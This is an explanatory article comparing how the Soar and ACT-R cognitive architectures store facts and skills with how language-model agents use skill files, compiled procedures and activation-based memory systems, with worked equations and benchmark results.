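Curated skills helped most when a task depended on specialised knowledge. One task was to identify flood risks from river data. The skill specified the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and the functions needed to apply it, and the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. But curated skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Sometimes a skill led the agent away from a simpler method that would have worked, much like the masking effect that Tambe and Rosenbloom described. Pass rates rose by about 20 points on tasks with short or medium-length skills, but by 0.7 points on the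 five tasks with the longest skills.

In the later version, one session wrote the skills without solving the task, and a fresh session then attempted the task with them available. Li and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in some of the most extreme results. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they checked, the second session never opened or mentioned the new skills. In one Claude Code task, writing the skill took up the run before the agent had produced an answer. Other skills contained errors stated as fact. One gave the coordinates in a 3D scan as millimetres, and both runs that used it gave a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000, though Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well. The losses therefore reflect problems with finding and producing skills as well as errors in them.

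Zep's study, published in November 2026, found the opposite. Claude Opus 5.5, as the teacher, attempted each task. Zep's compiler wrote skills from Claude's confirmed successes, and three weaker models then attempted the same tasks. The tasks were serving simulated bank customers, writing code to control everyday apps, and carrying out office operations under written policies. The skills raised the pass rate by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark.

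These findings are compatible because the models in SkillsBench wrote skills before solving the task, while Zep's compiler had a record of a solution that had passed an outside check, usually from a stronger model than the one that would use the skill. The weaker models then faced the same tasks, so Zep's main results mostly show that a skill can transfer a known solution. In the banking test, the gain was 17.0 points on tasks the teacher had always solved and 0.6 points on tasks it had never solved. Some banking skills also contained the names of tools that an agent would otherwise have had to find in a knowledge base.

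A smaller experiment by Chalef and colleagues suggests that the teacher doesn't have to be stronger than the student. Qwen3-8B learned from its own successful runs in ALFWorld and was tested in rooms it hadn't seen. Its success rate rose from 42.8% to 75.4% when its prompt contained an example of one fixed task type, and from 74.6% to 82.8% when the example matched the task. SKILL-DISCO also improved GPT-4o with skills from GPT-4o's own runs. Models can evidently learn useful procedures from their own successful runs, at least in environments as regular as ALFWorld.

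### Training reasoning into the weights

Developers can also train a model to answer directly where it first had to reason. This has the effect closest to that of chunking, because the model skips the intermediate steps and the agent doesn't have to find or read a stored skill.

*Distilling System 2 into System 1*, published by Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta in 2024, tested this idea. The model first answered questions using slow methods, such as rephrasing a question before answering it. The researchers kept the consistent answers and trained the model to produce them without the intermediate steps. This worked for several methods but failed for chain-of-thought reasoning on mathematics problems, so some reasoning apparently needs its written steps, at least in the models they tested.

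Training can also build the lessons of whole runs into a model. Retrospective Self-Distillation trains a model on its own runs over several rounds. Chalef and colleagues compared its published results on ALFWorld with those of their Zep skills, using the same model, Qwen3-8B. Training raised the success rate from 62.9% to 76.6%, a gain of 13.7 points. The skills raised it by 32.6 points from the lower of two starting scores and by 8.2 points from the higher. The starting scores and scaffolds differed too much to show which method is better, but the skills achieved comparable gains without training.

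A developer can also delete a bad skill or give a good one to another model, whereas fine-tuning applies to one model and is hard to reverse. Mi and colleagues add that fine-tuning can make a model forget other abilities.

### When a skill library costs more than it saves

Wray and colleagues predicted in 2025 that language-model agents would run into the utility problem once they began to save their reasoning. Minton's formula can be applied to a skill library by counting tokens instead of seconds. Suppose the model reads 5,000 tokens of skill descriptions on every task, and a skill saves 20,000 tokens on one task in ten:

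Utility = (20,000 × 0.1) − 5,000 = −3,000 tokens per task

The agent would use fewer tokens without the library. The library would break even if a skill were useful on one task in four, or if the descriptions shrank to 2,000 tokens.

In Zep's experiments on app-control tasks, the scaffold listed 62 skills in the prompt, which added about 2,300 tokens to every model call. That is about 34,500 tokens over 15 calls, although providers charge less for text repeated between calls. Tokens per successful run rose in seven of nine comparisons on these tasks. On the banking tasks, where runs are much longer, they fell in all eight comparisons, by 7.0% to 44.6%. Chalef and colleagues say their commercial service avoids this overhead by searching for relevant skills instead of listing them all.

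Counting turns can hide the problem, as counting decision cycles did in Soar. On WebArena, SKILL-DISCO reduced ReAct's turns by 13% but raised its cost by 5.5%, and reduced CodeAct's turns by 22% but raised its cost by 11.9%. Each turn cost more because the prompt now included the skill descriptions.

Creating a skill also costs something. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, include this cost in a simple condition for saving tokens:

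N × (m₀ − m) > k

N is the number of times the agent uses the compiled procedure, m₀ is the number of tokens a task takes without the procedure, m is the number it takes with the procedure, and k is the number of tokens spent compiling it.

They tested two ways of compiling the curated skills in SkillsBench. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned a skill and a request into programs before attempting the task. The typical task then took 0.71 times as many tokens as before, or 1.24 times as many including the tokens used for compiling. The model had to guess details such as file locations and data formats. On 32 of 84 tasks, a program visibly failed and the agent had to recover.

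The other method, SkillCache, starts after the agent has completed the task once. A language model reads the record of that run and turns the mechanical steps into programs. It leaves steps that need judgement in natural language and replaces details that depend on the request with variables. The scaffold replays the programs in a fresh copy of the environment before accepting them. When a similar request arrives, it runs the programs in sequence and calls the model only when it needs information, a judgement, or help with a failed program. A failed program works rather like an impasse, because it returns that one step to slower reasoning.

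When the agent repeated the same request, SkillCache used 81% fewer tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 74% fewer with Claude Opus 4.8, and average scores hardly changed. Written instructions based on the same run saved 67% and 52%, so turning the steps into code saved clearly more. Compiling procedures for all 87 tasks cost $67 with Sonnet and $116 with Opus. Using each procedure once saved $64 and $79, so the savings covered the cost after an average of 1.1 and 1.5 uses.

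Repeating an identical request is the easiest case, as it was for R1-Soar, so Ni and colleagues also changed the input data, file names or wording of requests for 24 tasks that the agent had originally solved. The savings were still 70% to 87%, and average scores rose slightly. But three of the Sonnet procedures gave wrong answers when the data changed, because they contained a fixed value that should have been a variable. Soar replaces identifiers with variables automatically, whereas SkillCache relies on a language model to identify which details might change.

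### How close this comes to chunking

SkillCache closes much of the gap that Wray and colleagues identified. It learns from one ordinary run, without a separate training stage. It also has no access to the correct answer, so, like Soar, it can save a mistaken procedure as readily as a correct one.

SkillCache still learns later than Soar because it has to wait for the whole task to finish, whereas Soar can learn a rule and reuse it within the same task. SkillCache also starts from a skill someone has already written, so it speeds up a known procedure rather than discovering a new one. SKILL-DISCO can discover procedures but needs a collection of successful runs.

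Finding the right skill is also still a problem for language-model agents, whereas Soar's matcher does it automatically. Ni and colleagues gave the agent the correct procedure for each task, so they didn't test whether it could find that procedure in a large library.

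## How do Soar and ACT-R separate facts from skills?

Soar and ACT-R separate facts from skills by how each takes effect. Skills are stored as rules, and a rule acts as soon as its conditions hold. A fact has no effect until a rule requests it, memory returns it to a buffer, and another rule uses it.

### What facts and rules can do

An ACT-R rule can solve 3 + 4 by using 3 and 4 to retrieve the chunk for 3 + 4 = 7. Another rule can solve 7 − 3 by using 3 and 7 to retrieve the same chunk. The compiled rule "IF the goal is to add 3 and 4, THEN report 7" is faster, but it can't help with 7 − 3 because it runs only from its conditions to its action. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) points out the same asymmetry in Soar, where any part of a stored fact can be used to retrieve it.

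Once a fact is in working memory, an agent can also compare it with another fact, reject it or put it into words. It can't do any of this with a rule, because rules test working memory and have no access to one another. A model could therefore land planes well without being able to explain how, unless it also had a description of the procedure stored as a fact.

Retrieving a fact takes time, can fail and returns only one item at a time. Soar's working memory has no size limit, so in principle an agent could avoid retrieval by keeping all its facts there. But Laird notes that matching rules takes significantly more computation as working memory grows, so a large collection of facts would slow the agent down.

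The same knowledge can exist in both forms, since production compilation can build a frequently retrieved fact into a rule. Retrieval normally requires a request, but ACT-R can spontaneously retrieve the most active chunk in memory if the retrieval buffer is empty and the chunk's activation exceeds a fixed threshold.

### Evidence from amnesia

The psychological evidence for two kinds of memory comes largely from people with brain damage. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (Zhang, 2026) describes a patient who had lost the use of his hippocampus. He couldn't remember whether he had eaten breakfast or recognise someone he had spoken to minutes before, but he could still hold an intelligent conversation using knowledge he had acquired before the damage.

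Patients with amnesia can learn new skills. In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that one such patient had learned to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer errors over three days of practice, although he didn't remember practising. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported similar results for reading mirror-reversed words. Their amnesic patients improved as quickly as healthy people and kept the skill for at least three months.

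These results alone don't prove that there are two systems, because skills might be easier to retain, so that damage to a single memory would remove facts first. In 1996, Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Squire found evidence against this explanation by asking people to predict rain or sunshine from partly reliable cards. Amnesic patients learned at a normal rate but remembered little about the training. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which impairs the basal ganglia, remembered the training but failed to learn the task.

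This opposite pattern fits ACT-R well. Anderson and colleagues associate its rules with the basal ganglia and its long-term facts with the temporal lobes and hippocampus. The evidence for separate learning systems is strong, but it doesn't show that people store skills as IF-THEN rules. Mirror tracing, for example, depends on fine motor control, which ACT-R models only approximately.

### How ACT-R chooses a fact

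Many chunks may match a request, and ACT-R retrieves the one with the highest activation:

A = B + Σ(W × S) + ε

- A is the chunk's activation.
- B is its base-level activation, which depends on past use.
- W is the attention given to one item in the current goal, and S is the strength of the association between that item and the chunk. ACT-R multiplies the two for each item and adds up the results (Σ). This part is called spreading activation.
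- ε is random noise, which changes from one retrieval to the next.

The base level of a chunk that the model has used n times is:

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

Each t is the time in seconds since one of those uses, ln is the natural logarithm, and d is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. Each use therefore adds to the sum an amount that shrinks over time. The formula comes from 1991 work by John Anderson and Lael Schooler. They studied how well the history of an item, such as a word in newspaper headlines, predicts when it will occur again, and found that B tracks the logarithm of the odds that the item will be needed.

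Suppose a model used fact A 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds ago, and fact B once, 2 seconds ago. With d = 0.5, the traces of fact A are 0.316, 0.100 and 0.032. Their sum is 0.448, which has a logarithm of −0.80. Fact B has one trace of 0.707, which has a logarithm of −0.35. Fact B is therefore more active, although the model has used it less often.

If the model uses neither fact for another 1,000 seconds, the base levels fall to −2.48 for fact A and −3.45 for fact B. Fact A overtakes fact B within the first five seconds, because a very recent trace fades fastest. After a long delay, the differences between the times of use hardly matter, and fact A's advantage approaches ln 3, or about 1.10, because the model has used it three times as often. The advantage from frequent use therefore outlasts the advantage from a single very recent use.

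### From activation to behaviour

ACT-R retrieves a chunk only if its activation exceeds a threshold, τ. Because activation is noisy, the result is a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

Here A is the activation before noise, and s sets the amount of noise, typically about 0.4. If τ is −2 and the context doesn't favour either fact, the chances of retrieving the two facts are:

| | Activation at first | Chance of retrieval | Activation 1,000 seconds later | Chance of retrieval |
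|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A (three uses) | −0.80 | 95% | −2.48 | 23% |
| Fact B (one use) | −0.35 | 98% | −3.45 | 3% |

Activation also determines how long a successful retrieval takes:

T = F × e^(−A)

F is a constant that converts activation into seconds. Anderson and colleagues found that F is usually close to 0.35 × e^τ, so a chunk at the threshold takes about 0.35 seconds to retrieve. In the example, fact A would at first take about 0.11 seconds and fact B about 0.07.

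These equations also predict how people speed up with practice. If someone uses a fact at regular intervals, its base level is roughly C + 0.5 × ln(n), where C depends on the spacing. The retrieval time is then proportional to 1/√n. This is a case of the power law that Newell and Rosenbloom explained by the learning of patterns. We therefore can't tell from a speed-up of this form whether a person has learned a new rule or just retrieves the old facts faster.

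### The fan effect

Spreading activation makes facts easier to retrieve when they are relevant to the current goal, but this help weakens if an item in the goal is connected to many facts. ACT-R divides attention equally, so W is 1 divided by the number of items, and it calculates the strength of each association as:

S = M − ln(fan)

M is a constant, often about 2, and the fan is the number of facts connected to the item. When M is 2, the strength is 2 for an item that appears in one fact and 0.90 for one that appears in three.

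Peter Pirolli and Anderson tested this in 1985. For ten days, participants practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". Some people and places appeared in one sentence and others in three. Participants took longer to recognise a sentence if its person or place appeared in others. Practice reduced this delay, but it was still substantial on the last day. By then, participants recognised even the sentences with the most overlap faster than they had recognised the easiest ones at first.

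In the ACT-R model, a sentence whose person and place each appear in three sentences gets 0.73 less activation than one whose person and place appear only once. If both sentences have been practiced equally, the first should take about 2.1 times as long to retrieve. To fit the recognition times, Anderson and colleagues added 597 milliseconds for reading and pressing a key, and set F to 890 milliseconds. The correlation between the model and the data was 0.986.

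This high correlation is impressive, but it is a weak test of a model with adjustable constants. The threshold and F vary considerably between ACT-R models. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) argues that published definitions, such as that of the decay rate, also differ without explanation, and that the ACT-R literature calls quantities log odds without proving that they are. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 journal papers on ACT-R from the previous two years and found that none evaluated a model by likelihood, the probability of the observed data if the model were correct. The paper recommends likelihood because this measure accounts for how much the data should vary and lets researchers compare models on the same scale.

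### How ACT-R learns which rules work

ACT-R chooses facts by activation but chooses rules by utility, which it now learns from reward:

new U = old U + α × (R − Δt − old U)

U is the rule's utility, R is the reward, Δt is the time in seconds between the rule's firing and the reward, and α is the learning rate. (Stocco and colleagues print the part in brackets with its sign reversed, which would push the utility away from the reward instead of towards it.)

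Suppose a rule starts with a utility of 0, the learning rate is 0.2, and a reward of 10 arrives two seconds after the rule fires. The reward minus the delay is 8, so the utility rises to 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. A repeat raises it to 1.6 + 0.2 × (8 − 1.6) = 2.88, and further repeats bring it closer to 8. ACT-R updates every rule that has fired since the last reward. A rule that fired six seconds before the reward would approach only 4, so the model becomes more likely to choose quicker routes to the same result.

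In ACT-R, a fact's activation rises whenever the model uses it, even if the fact is wrong, so a model that keeps retrieving 3 + 4 = 8 makes that mistake easier to repeat. But a rule's utility rises only if the reward, minus the delay before it arrives, is higher than the rule's current utility.

### When Soar stored everything as rules

Soar originally had no separate memory for facts. In the 1980s it stored all long-term knowledge as rules, with facts in the rules' THEN parts. For example, a rule might add the information that Fido is a dog whenever Soar was thinking about Fido. *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) found that this design made facts easy to represent but hard to learn and retrieve.

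A fact is true in every context, which suggests that its rule should have no conditions. But a rule without conditions always fires, and thousands of them would fill working memory with irrelevant information. Soar therefore learned a network of rules that told objects apart by the letters in their names. After learning about Fred, it learned about Fido with a rule like this:

- IF Soar has retrieved Fred, whose third letter is E, and the name in view has D as its third letter, THEN reject Fred and retrieve Fido.

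Learning was difficult because chunking turns whatever Soar examined while reasoning into conditions of the new rule. In one experiment, Soar had to learn to respond "bej" when it saw the nonsense word "gaf". To find "bej" in its network, it examined the letter B, which became a condition of the learned rule, so the rule could produce the answer only if part of the answer was already present. Rosenbloom and colleagues solved this by having Soar build a new description of the answer, such as "begins with B", and store that instead. Soar could then retrieve the description from "gaf" and use it to retrieve "bej".

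Rosenbloom and colleagues admitted that Soar had to go through "a number of contortions" to learn such facts. They still advised against rushing to add new memories, because each one might interfere with the existing mechanisms and, if added too early, would hide what those mechanisms could do.

Soar could store facts as rules, but even its designers found the process awkward. Soar's developers later added two declarative memories, one for general facts and one for experiences. According to *Analogical Concept Memory for Architectures Implementing the Common Model of Cognition* (2022), these let Soar agents reason in more complex ways than before. This is a practical argument for separating facts from skills that doesn't depend on the evidence from amnesia.

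### Soar's semantic memory

Semantic memory holds general facts, such as the meanings of words or a robot's map of a building. Soar doesn't store these facts automatically, so a rule has to issue a command to store them, or a designer can load them from an existing database.

A rule retrieves a fact by creating a cue, such as "a room that has a trash can in it". The *Semantic Memory* chapter of Soar's manual explains that the cue can leave out most of the record, but everything it includes must match. A cue can also exclude particular records or select the one with the highest value of some attribute. If nothing matches, Soar reports a failure. Rules can test for this, so an agent can detect that it lacks a fact and look elsewhere.

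If several records match, Soar by default returns the one it stored or retrieved most recently. Designers can choose ACT-R's base-level activation instead. To save computation, Soar keeps exact times for only the ten most recent uses and estimates the effect of the rest. Designers can also turn on spreading activation, which favours facts linked to the contents of working memory. Laird gives the example of someone in a canoe who hears the word "bank". The concept of a river is already active, so the riverbank meaning becomes easier to retrieve than the financial one.

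Soar puts a copy of the fact into working memory, so an agent can change the copy without altering the original. If the agent then stores the copy, Soar replaces the entire original record. An agent that stores only one new detail can therefore lose everything else the record contained.

### Soar's episodic memory

Episodic memory records what the agent has experienced. At the end of each decision, Soar automatically saves a snapshot of the top state, which contains the original task and the latest input from perception. It doesn't save the substates in which it resolves impasses, so episodic memory isn't a full record of the agent's reasoning.

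The cue for an episode is a partial description of a whole situation. If a person asks a robot to fetch an object, for example, the robot can search for an episode in which it saw that object. Soar returns the most recent episode that matches the whole cue, or the closest match if none does. The agent can then step backwards or forwards through neighbouring episodes to find what led to an event or followed it. Soar agents have used episodes to learn the effects of their actions and to remember to do something later.

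Soar saves space by storing only what changed between snapshots. The memory still grows, and old episodes gradually take longer to retrieve, though recent ones don't. Designers can limit the growth by leaving out details that change constantly, such as raw sensor readings.

| | ACT-R declarative memory | Soar semantic memory | Soar episodic memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Facts and some experiences, as chunks | General facts, as linked records | Snapshots of the top state |
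| When items enter | Automatically, when a buffer clears | When a rule or designer stores them | Automatically, after each decision |
| What a cue describes | A chunk | A single record | A whole situation |
| Choice among equal matches | Highest activation | Most recent use, by default | Most recent episode |

ACT-R can store experiences in its single declarative memory, but it doesn't automatically record the contents of all its buffers together or the order of events. A model that needs this information must take extra steps to store it in chunks.

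### Data and metadata

Laird distinguishes an agent's data from its metadata. The data are the facts, rules, goals and perceptions that make up the agent's knowledge. The metadata are what the architecture records about the data, such as activation, utility and which rule produced a result. Only the architecture can read or change the metadata, a separation Laird calls a "wall".

In the earlier example, ACT-R's rules had no access to the base levels of fact A (−0.80) and fact B (−0.35). The model could detect only which fact was retrieved and how long retrieval took. It could still influence activation indirectly. Taatgen explains that a model can deliberately learn a fact by rehearsing it, because each repetition automatically raises the fact's activation.

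Rules can also read a third kind of information, which they cannot change. It includes reports that a module is busy or that a retrieval has failed and, in Soar, the description of an impasse.

Laird questions whether rules must be completely cut off from metadata, such as a retrieved fact's activation. If rules could read activation, an agent might use it to judge how far to trust its memory. People make similar judgments, and can feel sure that they know a name even when they can't recall it. But the agent would have to learn what the activation values meant. Laird is more doubtful about letting rules change metadata, because this would interfere with the processes that maintain it.

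*Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules of the Cognitive Architecture* (Innerebner, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) proposes a recommender system that would store each song a user has played as a chunk and use rules to raise the activation of particular songs. One rule, for example, would boost the next track on an album after the user played the previous one. The system could then explain a recommendation by naming the rule behind it. But activation would no longer depend only on past use and context, and a badly chosen boost could outweigh both. Innerebner and colleagues haven't yet tested the design.

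### Is the line in the right place?

Zhang argues that ACT-R separates facts from skills in the wrong place. One of its rules for addition tests whether one number is the sum of two others. Zhang thinks this relationship belongs in declarative memory because it is part of our understanding of the world. Procedural memory usually refers to skills such as driving or riding a bicycle.

ACT-R's defenders can reply that the theory separates facts from skills by how the agent uses knowledge, not by its subject. A chunk contains the fact that 3 + 4 = 7, and a rule specifies what to do with such a fact. After compilation, a rule can contain the sum too, but the agent can use that copy only in the situation the rule describes. This answers the objection to the definition, but it doesn't show that the same kind of memory handles both mental arithmetic and the movements of cycling.

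Zhang also objects that ACT-R learns skills from the top down, starting with explicit knowledge, while people often learn to do something before they can describe it. CLARION, another architecture, works from the bottom up. Its neural network learns by trial and error which actions succeed, and the system then extracts explicit rules from the successes. ACT-R can also learn from trial and error, since rewards change the utilities of its rules, but production compilation can only build new rules from existing ones, so the objection has some force. However, Zhang acknowledges that CLARION hasn't reproduced as many human behaviours as ACT-R.

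Other researchers question whether long-term knowledge needs separate stores. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024) describes a system with a single long-term memory, divided into sets of statements that apply in particular contexts. Companion's designers give priority to reasoning about concepts, whereas Soar's give priority to skills. According to the paper, Soar's approach has made it both general and fast enough for practical use. The best way to divide memory may therefore depend on what the agent has to do.

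The boundary between semantic and episodic memory is less certain than the one between facts and skills. Zhang notes that amnesic patients who can't retain new experiences also find it almost impossible to learn new facts, although they may keep old ones. Learning facts therefore seems to depend on remembering experiences in people, whereas a Soar agent can store a fact without consulting its episodic memory. But in 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with early damage to the hippocampus who had poor memory for daily events but had learned a normal range of facts at school.

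*Analogical Concept Memory for Architectures Implementing the Common Model of Cognition* proposes linking Soar's two declarative memories with an additional memory that compares similar experiences and extracts general concepts from them. Laird considers having one declarative memory or two the least fundamental difference between ACT-R and Soar, because both keep facts separate from rules.

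## Where does a language-model agent keep its facts and its skills?

A language-model agent keeps both facts and skills in the model's weights and in text files that the model reads. It keeps other skills in the scaffold's code. Soar and ACT-R separate facts from skills by how each takes effect, but this distinction is less clear in a language-model agent.

### CoALA's memory scheme

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, adapted Soar's memories to language models. Their framework, CoALA, has four kinds of memory:

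- Working memory: the variables that the scaffold keeps from one model call to the next, such as the goal, recent observations and retrieved items. The scaffold builds each prompt from some of these variables and stores the model's output as new ones.
- Episodic memory: records of what the agent did and observed earlier.
- Semantic memory: knowledge about the world and the agent itself. It can be a fixed collection, such as Wikipedia, or one that the agent adds to.
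- Procedural memory: the model's weights and the agent's code. The code includes procedures for particular actions and the main loop that decides what to do.

Episodic and semantic memory can start empty, but a designer has to write the first procedures, because the agent can't run without them.

A present-day coding agent fits into this scheme as follows:

| Part of the agent | CoALA's category | How it takes effect |
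|---|---|---|
| The conversation so far and the scaffold's variables | Working | The scaffold puts them in the next prompt |
| Logs of earlier sessions | Episodic | The agent searches and reads them |
| Notes about the project | Semantic | The scaffold adds them to the prompt, or the agent opens them |
| Skill folders | Procedural | The model reads the instructions and may run the programs |
| The scaffold's code | Procedural | It runs automatically |
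| The model's weights | Procedural | They shape every output |

CoALA classes a model's weights as procedural memory, but the label fits badly because the weights hold facts as well as skills. A model can name the capital of France without retrieving it from a separate store. The label makes some sense, since the weights, like production rules, work without a retrieval request. But the model can also state the fact or compare it with another, which ACT-R allows only for facts in declarative memory.

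Skill files don't fit procedural memory well. The language model has to match the task to a skill's description, open the file and work out what the instructions require, so the file is declarative in ACT-R's terms. Taatgen and Lee's model of the air traffic game also began with instructions stored as facts, which general rules fetched and carried out one at a time. A language model's weights play the role of those general rules. The programs in a skill folder are closer to procedural memory, but the language model still has to call them.

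*Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that skills, facts and episodes are often the same kind of text with different tags. Soar and ACT-R enforce the distinction between facts and skills, so a stored fact can never fire as a rule. In a language-model agent, a note filed as a fact can contain an instruction, and the model may follow it.

### How Generative Agents chooses memories

Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, became an early model for episodic memory in language-model agents. A language model controls each of its 25 characters, who live in a small village. Each character has a log of observations, to which the model periodically adds reflections. These may summarize recent events ("Klaus worked in the lab all day") or draw a conclusion from them, for example that Klaus is passionate about research.

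To choose which memories go into the prompt, the scaffold gives each one a score that adds up recency, importance and relevance. ACT-R's activation is also a sum, but its terms are different:

| | Generative Agents | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Counts only the time since the last retrieval | Counts the time since every past use |
| Frequency | No effect | Each use adds to activation |
| Importance | The model's rating from 1 to 10 | No equivalent |
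| Relevance | Similarity in meaning to the current situation | Associations with items in the goal, weaker for items linked to many facts |
| Noise | None | Varies from one retrieval to the next |
| Weak matches | The highest-ranked memories still enter the prompt | Retrieval fails below a threshold |

Generative Agents' recency score decays exponentially. If each hour multiplies it by 0.995, the score falls by about 99% between 100 and 1,000 hours after the last retrieval. In ACT-R, if the decay rate is 0.5, the trace of a single use falls by only 68% over the same period. Generative Agents therefore has to rely on importance and relevance to retrieve a memory that has long gone unused, even if the agent once used it often.

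The importance rating has no counterpart in ACT-R because activation estimates only how likely the agent is to need a memory. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) argues that what to keep should also depend on the loss if the agent can't recover the information or uses it wrongly. If an agent needs to know about a user's allergy in one conversation out of 100, and forgetting it loses 1,000 units, the expected loss is 10 units per conversation. If it needs the user's favourite font in half of all conversations, and forgetting that loses two units, the expected loss is only one unit per conversation, although ranking by frequency alone would favour the font.

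That is a good reason for an importance term, but a model's rating is a rough substitute for the harm an error would cause. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) criticises Generative Agents for using such ratings with fixed weights chosen by hand. It also notes that the score affects only retrieval, not what the agent forgets.

Wray and colleagues compared Generative Agents with the usual requirements for episodic memory and found two important gaps. The first is that the agents can't deliberately construct a retrieval cue. The scaffold retrieves memories automatically, using objects in the current situation, so an agent can't decide to search for the last time it saw a particular person. A Soar agent can make such a search by describing the situation it wants to find.

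The second gap is in how agents encode context. People remember an event more easily when their surroundings match those in which it happened. Returning to a childhood home, for example, brings back memories of living there. Generative Agents records the objects in a scene but not the full context, and it compares memories by their meaning.

*eMEM* (2026) offers some evidence that this matters. In its experiments with agents in physical environments, a memory modelled on Generative Agents scored 16 to 20 points below the full eMEM system on telling similar scenes apart, recalling a scene from a partial cue and identifying where a memory came from. Ranking memories by recency and similarity doesn't help much to distinguish two that are both recent and similar.

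### Activation in newer memory systems

Several newer systems borrow more directly from ACT-R. *SYNAPSE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adopts its fan effect, in which the more facts a cue is linked to, the less it helps retrieve each one. The system stores a conversation as a graph. Some nodes are individual turns, and others are concepts that a language model extracts every five turns.

Suppose a user asks about "that guy from the ski trip". SYNAPSE first activates the nodes that match the question's words or meaning. Activation then spreads along the links in three rounds:

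u = (1 − δ) × a + Σ(0.8 × w × a′ / fan)

- u is the node's new activation before SYNAPSE suppresses weaker competitors.
- a is the node's activation from the previous round, and δ is the share it loses, normally 0.5.
- a′ is the activation of a neighbouring node, w is the strength of the link from it, and fan is the number of links leaving that neighbour.

A neighbour with an activation of 1 and a single link of strength 1 passes on 0.8. If it has four such links, it passes 0.2 along each. In the example, activation can spread from the ski trip to Mark and then to a record of the user's break-up with him, although the question doesn't mention Mark or the break-up. Each node's final score combines its activation with similarity and a measure of how central the node is to the whole graph.

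Jiang and colleagues tested SYNAPSE with GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long fictional conversations. The table shows F1 scores, which measure how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. The overall score leaves out trick questions about things that never happened.

| Version | Overall | Questions about time | Questions that link several facts | Open-domain questions |
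|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SYNAPSE | 40.5 | 50.1 | 35.7 | 25.9 |
| Without the fan effect | 36.1 | 48.5 | 30.2 | 16.8 |
| Without node decay (δ = 0) | 30.7 | 14.2 | 34.8 | 24.5 |
| Without spreading activation | 30.5 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 18.2 |
| Similarity alone | 25.2 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 12.5 |

The fan effect made a clear difference because it keeps nodes for people and topics that come up often from gaining too much activation and crowding out more specific memories.

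The result for node decay is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues conclude that decay lets SYNAPSE distinguish current facts from obsolete ones. But in the published equation, δ controls how much activation a node loses between rounds of a single search, and is unrelated to the age of a memory. Time affects the strength of links between turns, which this test left unchanged. The equation therefore doesn't explain why scores on questions about time fell so much.

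SYNAPSE's lead over the best alternative was also small. Zep's graph-based memory scored 39.7.

Tests of two other systems support the case for following associations. In *HeLa-Mem* (2026), removing spreading activation lowered the LoCoMo score from 34.74 to 32.19. In *RippleMem* (2026), removing the search through linked memories lowered accuracy, as judged by a language model, from 87.14% to 83.12%. The two studies used different measures, so their scores can't be compared.

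Forgetting has much weaker support. HeLa-Mem's score hardly changed when its developers turned forgetting off, which they attribute to conversations of only about 300 turns. *ZenBrain* (2026) reports that forgetting changed retrieval precision by about 0.2 percentage points, well within the noise, in a test with 600 facts over a simulated 14 days. The main benefit of forgetting may be a smaller store. Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, reduced a store of software issues by 58%, mainly by removing duplicates. On a separate test with long personal chats, their system answered 70.1% of questions correctly, compared with 71.2% for ordinary retrieval.

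None of these experiments isolates ACT-R's base-level equation. *Memory Bear AI* (2025) describes a commercial system that uses the equation to decide what to forget. When a memory's activation falls below a threshold, the system marks it for removal.

Copying the equation exactly could also cause trouble. Since every use would strengthen a memory, an agent could keep retrieving one that was popular but misleading. Danig (2026), in *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems*, proposes counting only uses that led to a confirmed success:

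B = ln(n + 1) − d × ln(t + 1) + β × κ

B is the base level, n is the number of successful uses, t is the time since the last qualifying event, and d is the rate of decay. κ is the memory's importance, and β determines how much importance counts. The formula combines ACT-R's recency and frequency with the importance term from Generative Agents. *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems* (2026) takes a simpler approach, in which retrieval doesn't change the memory.

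Danig hasn't yet tested the design, but names a strong baseline for it: search combined with notes that a language model periodically rewrites. In an internal Anthropic evaluation, this combination scored 61%, compared with 53% for search alone, and used fewer tokens. An activation system should have to outperform it to justify the added complexity.

In ACT-R, activation also affects how the model learns the value of its rules, because low activation slows retrieval and so delays the reward. Fan and Lan (2026) reviewed 42 specialised systems in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* and found none that links activation, retrieval time and the value of actions in this way. Their ratings are provisional and come from a single coder. It's also unclear whether an engineer would want to link all three, since ACT-R's delays are there to match human timing.

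### Do separate stores help?

Many experiments show that adding memory helps an agent. In *BrainMem* (2026), adding working, episodic and semantic memory one after another raised an agent's success on household tasks from 64.0% to 76.0%. But these experiments don't show whether the memories need to be separate. To test that, an experiment would have to compare divided and undivided stores that hold the same kinds of knowledge.

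Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a comparison in *TTSE*. Their system learns two banks of written rules from an agent's experience. The FACT bank contains descriptions of the environment, such as "objects inside closed containers are not visible until the container is opened". The TIP bank contains advice in the form "under this condition, do this".

A language model classifies each rule by whether it is about the environment or the agent, and by whether breaking it makes the task fail or only makes the agent less efficient. If this leaves any doubt, the rule becomes a TIP, so that advice valid only in some situations doesn't enter the FACT bank as a general truth.

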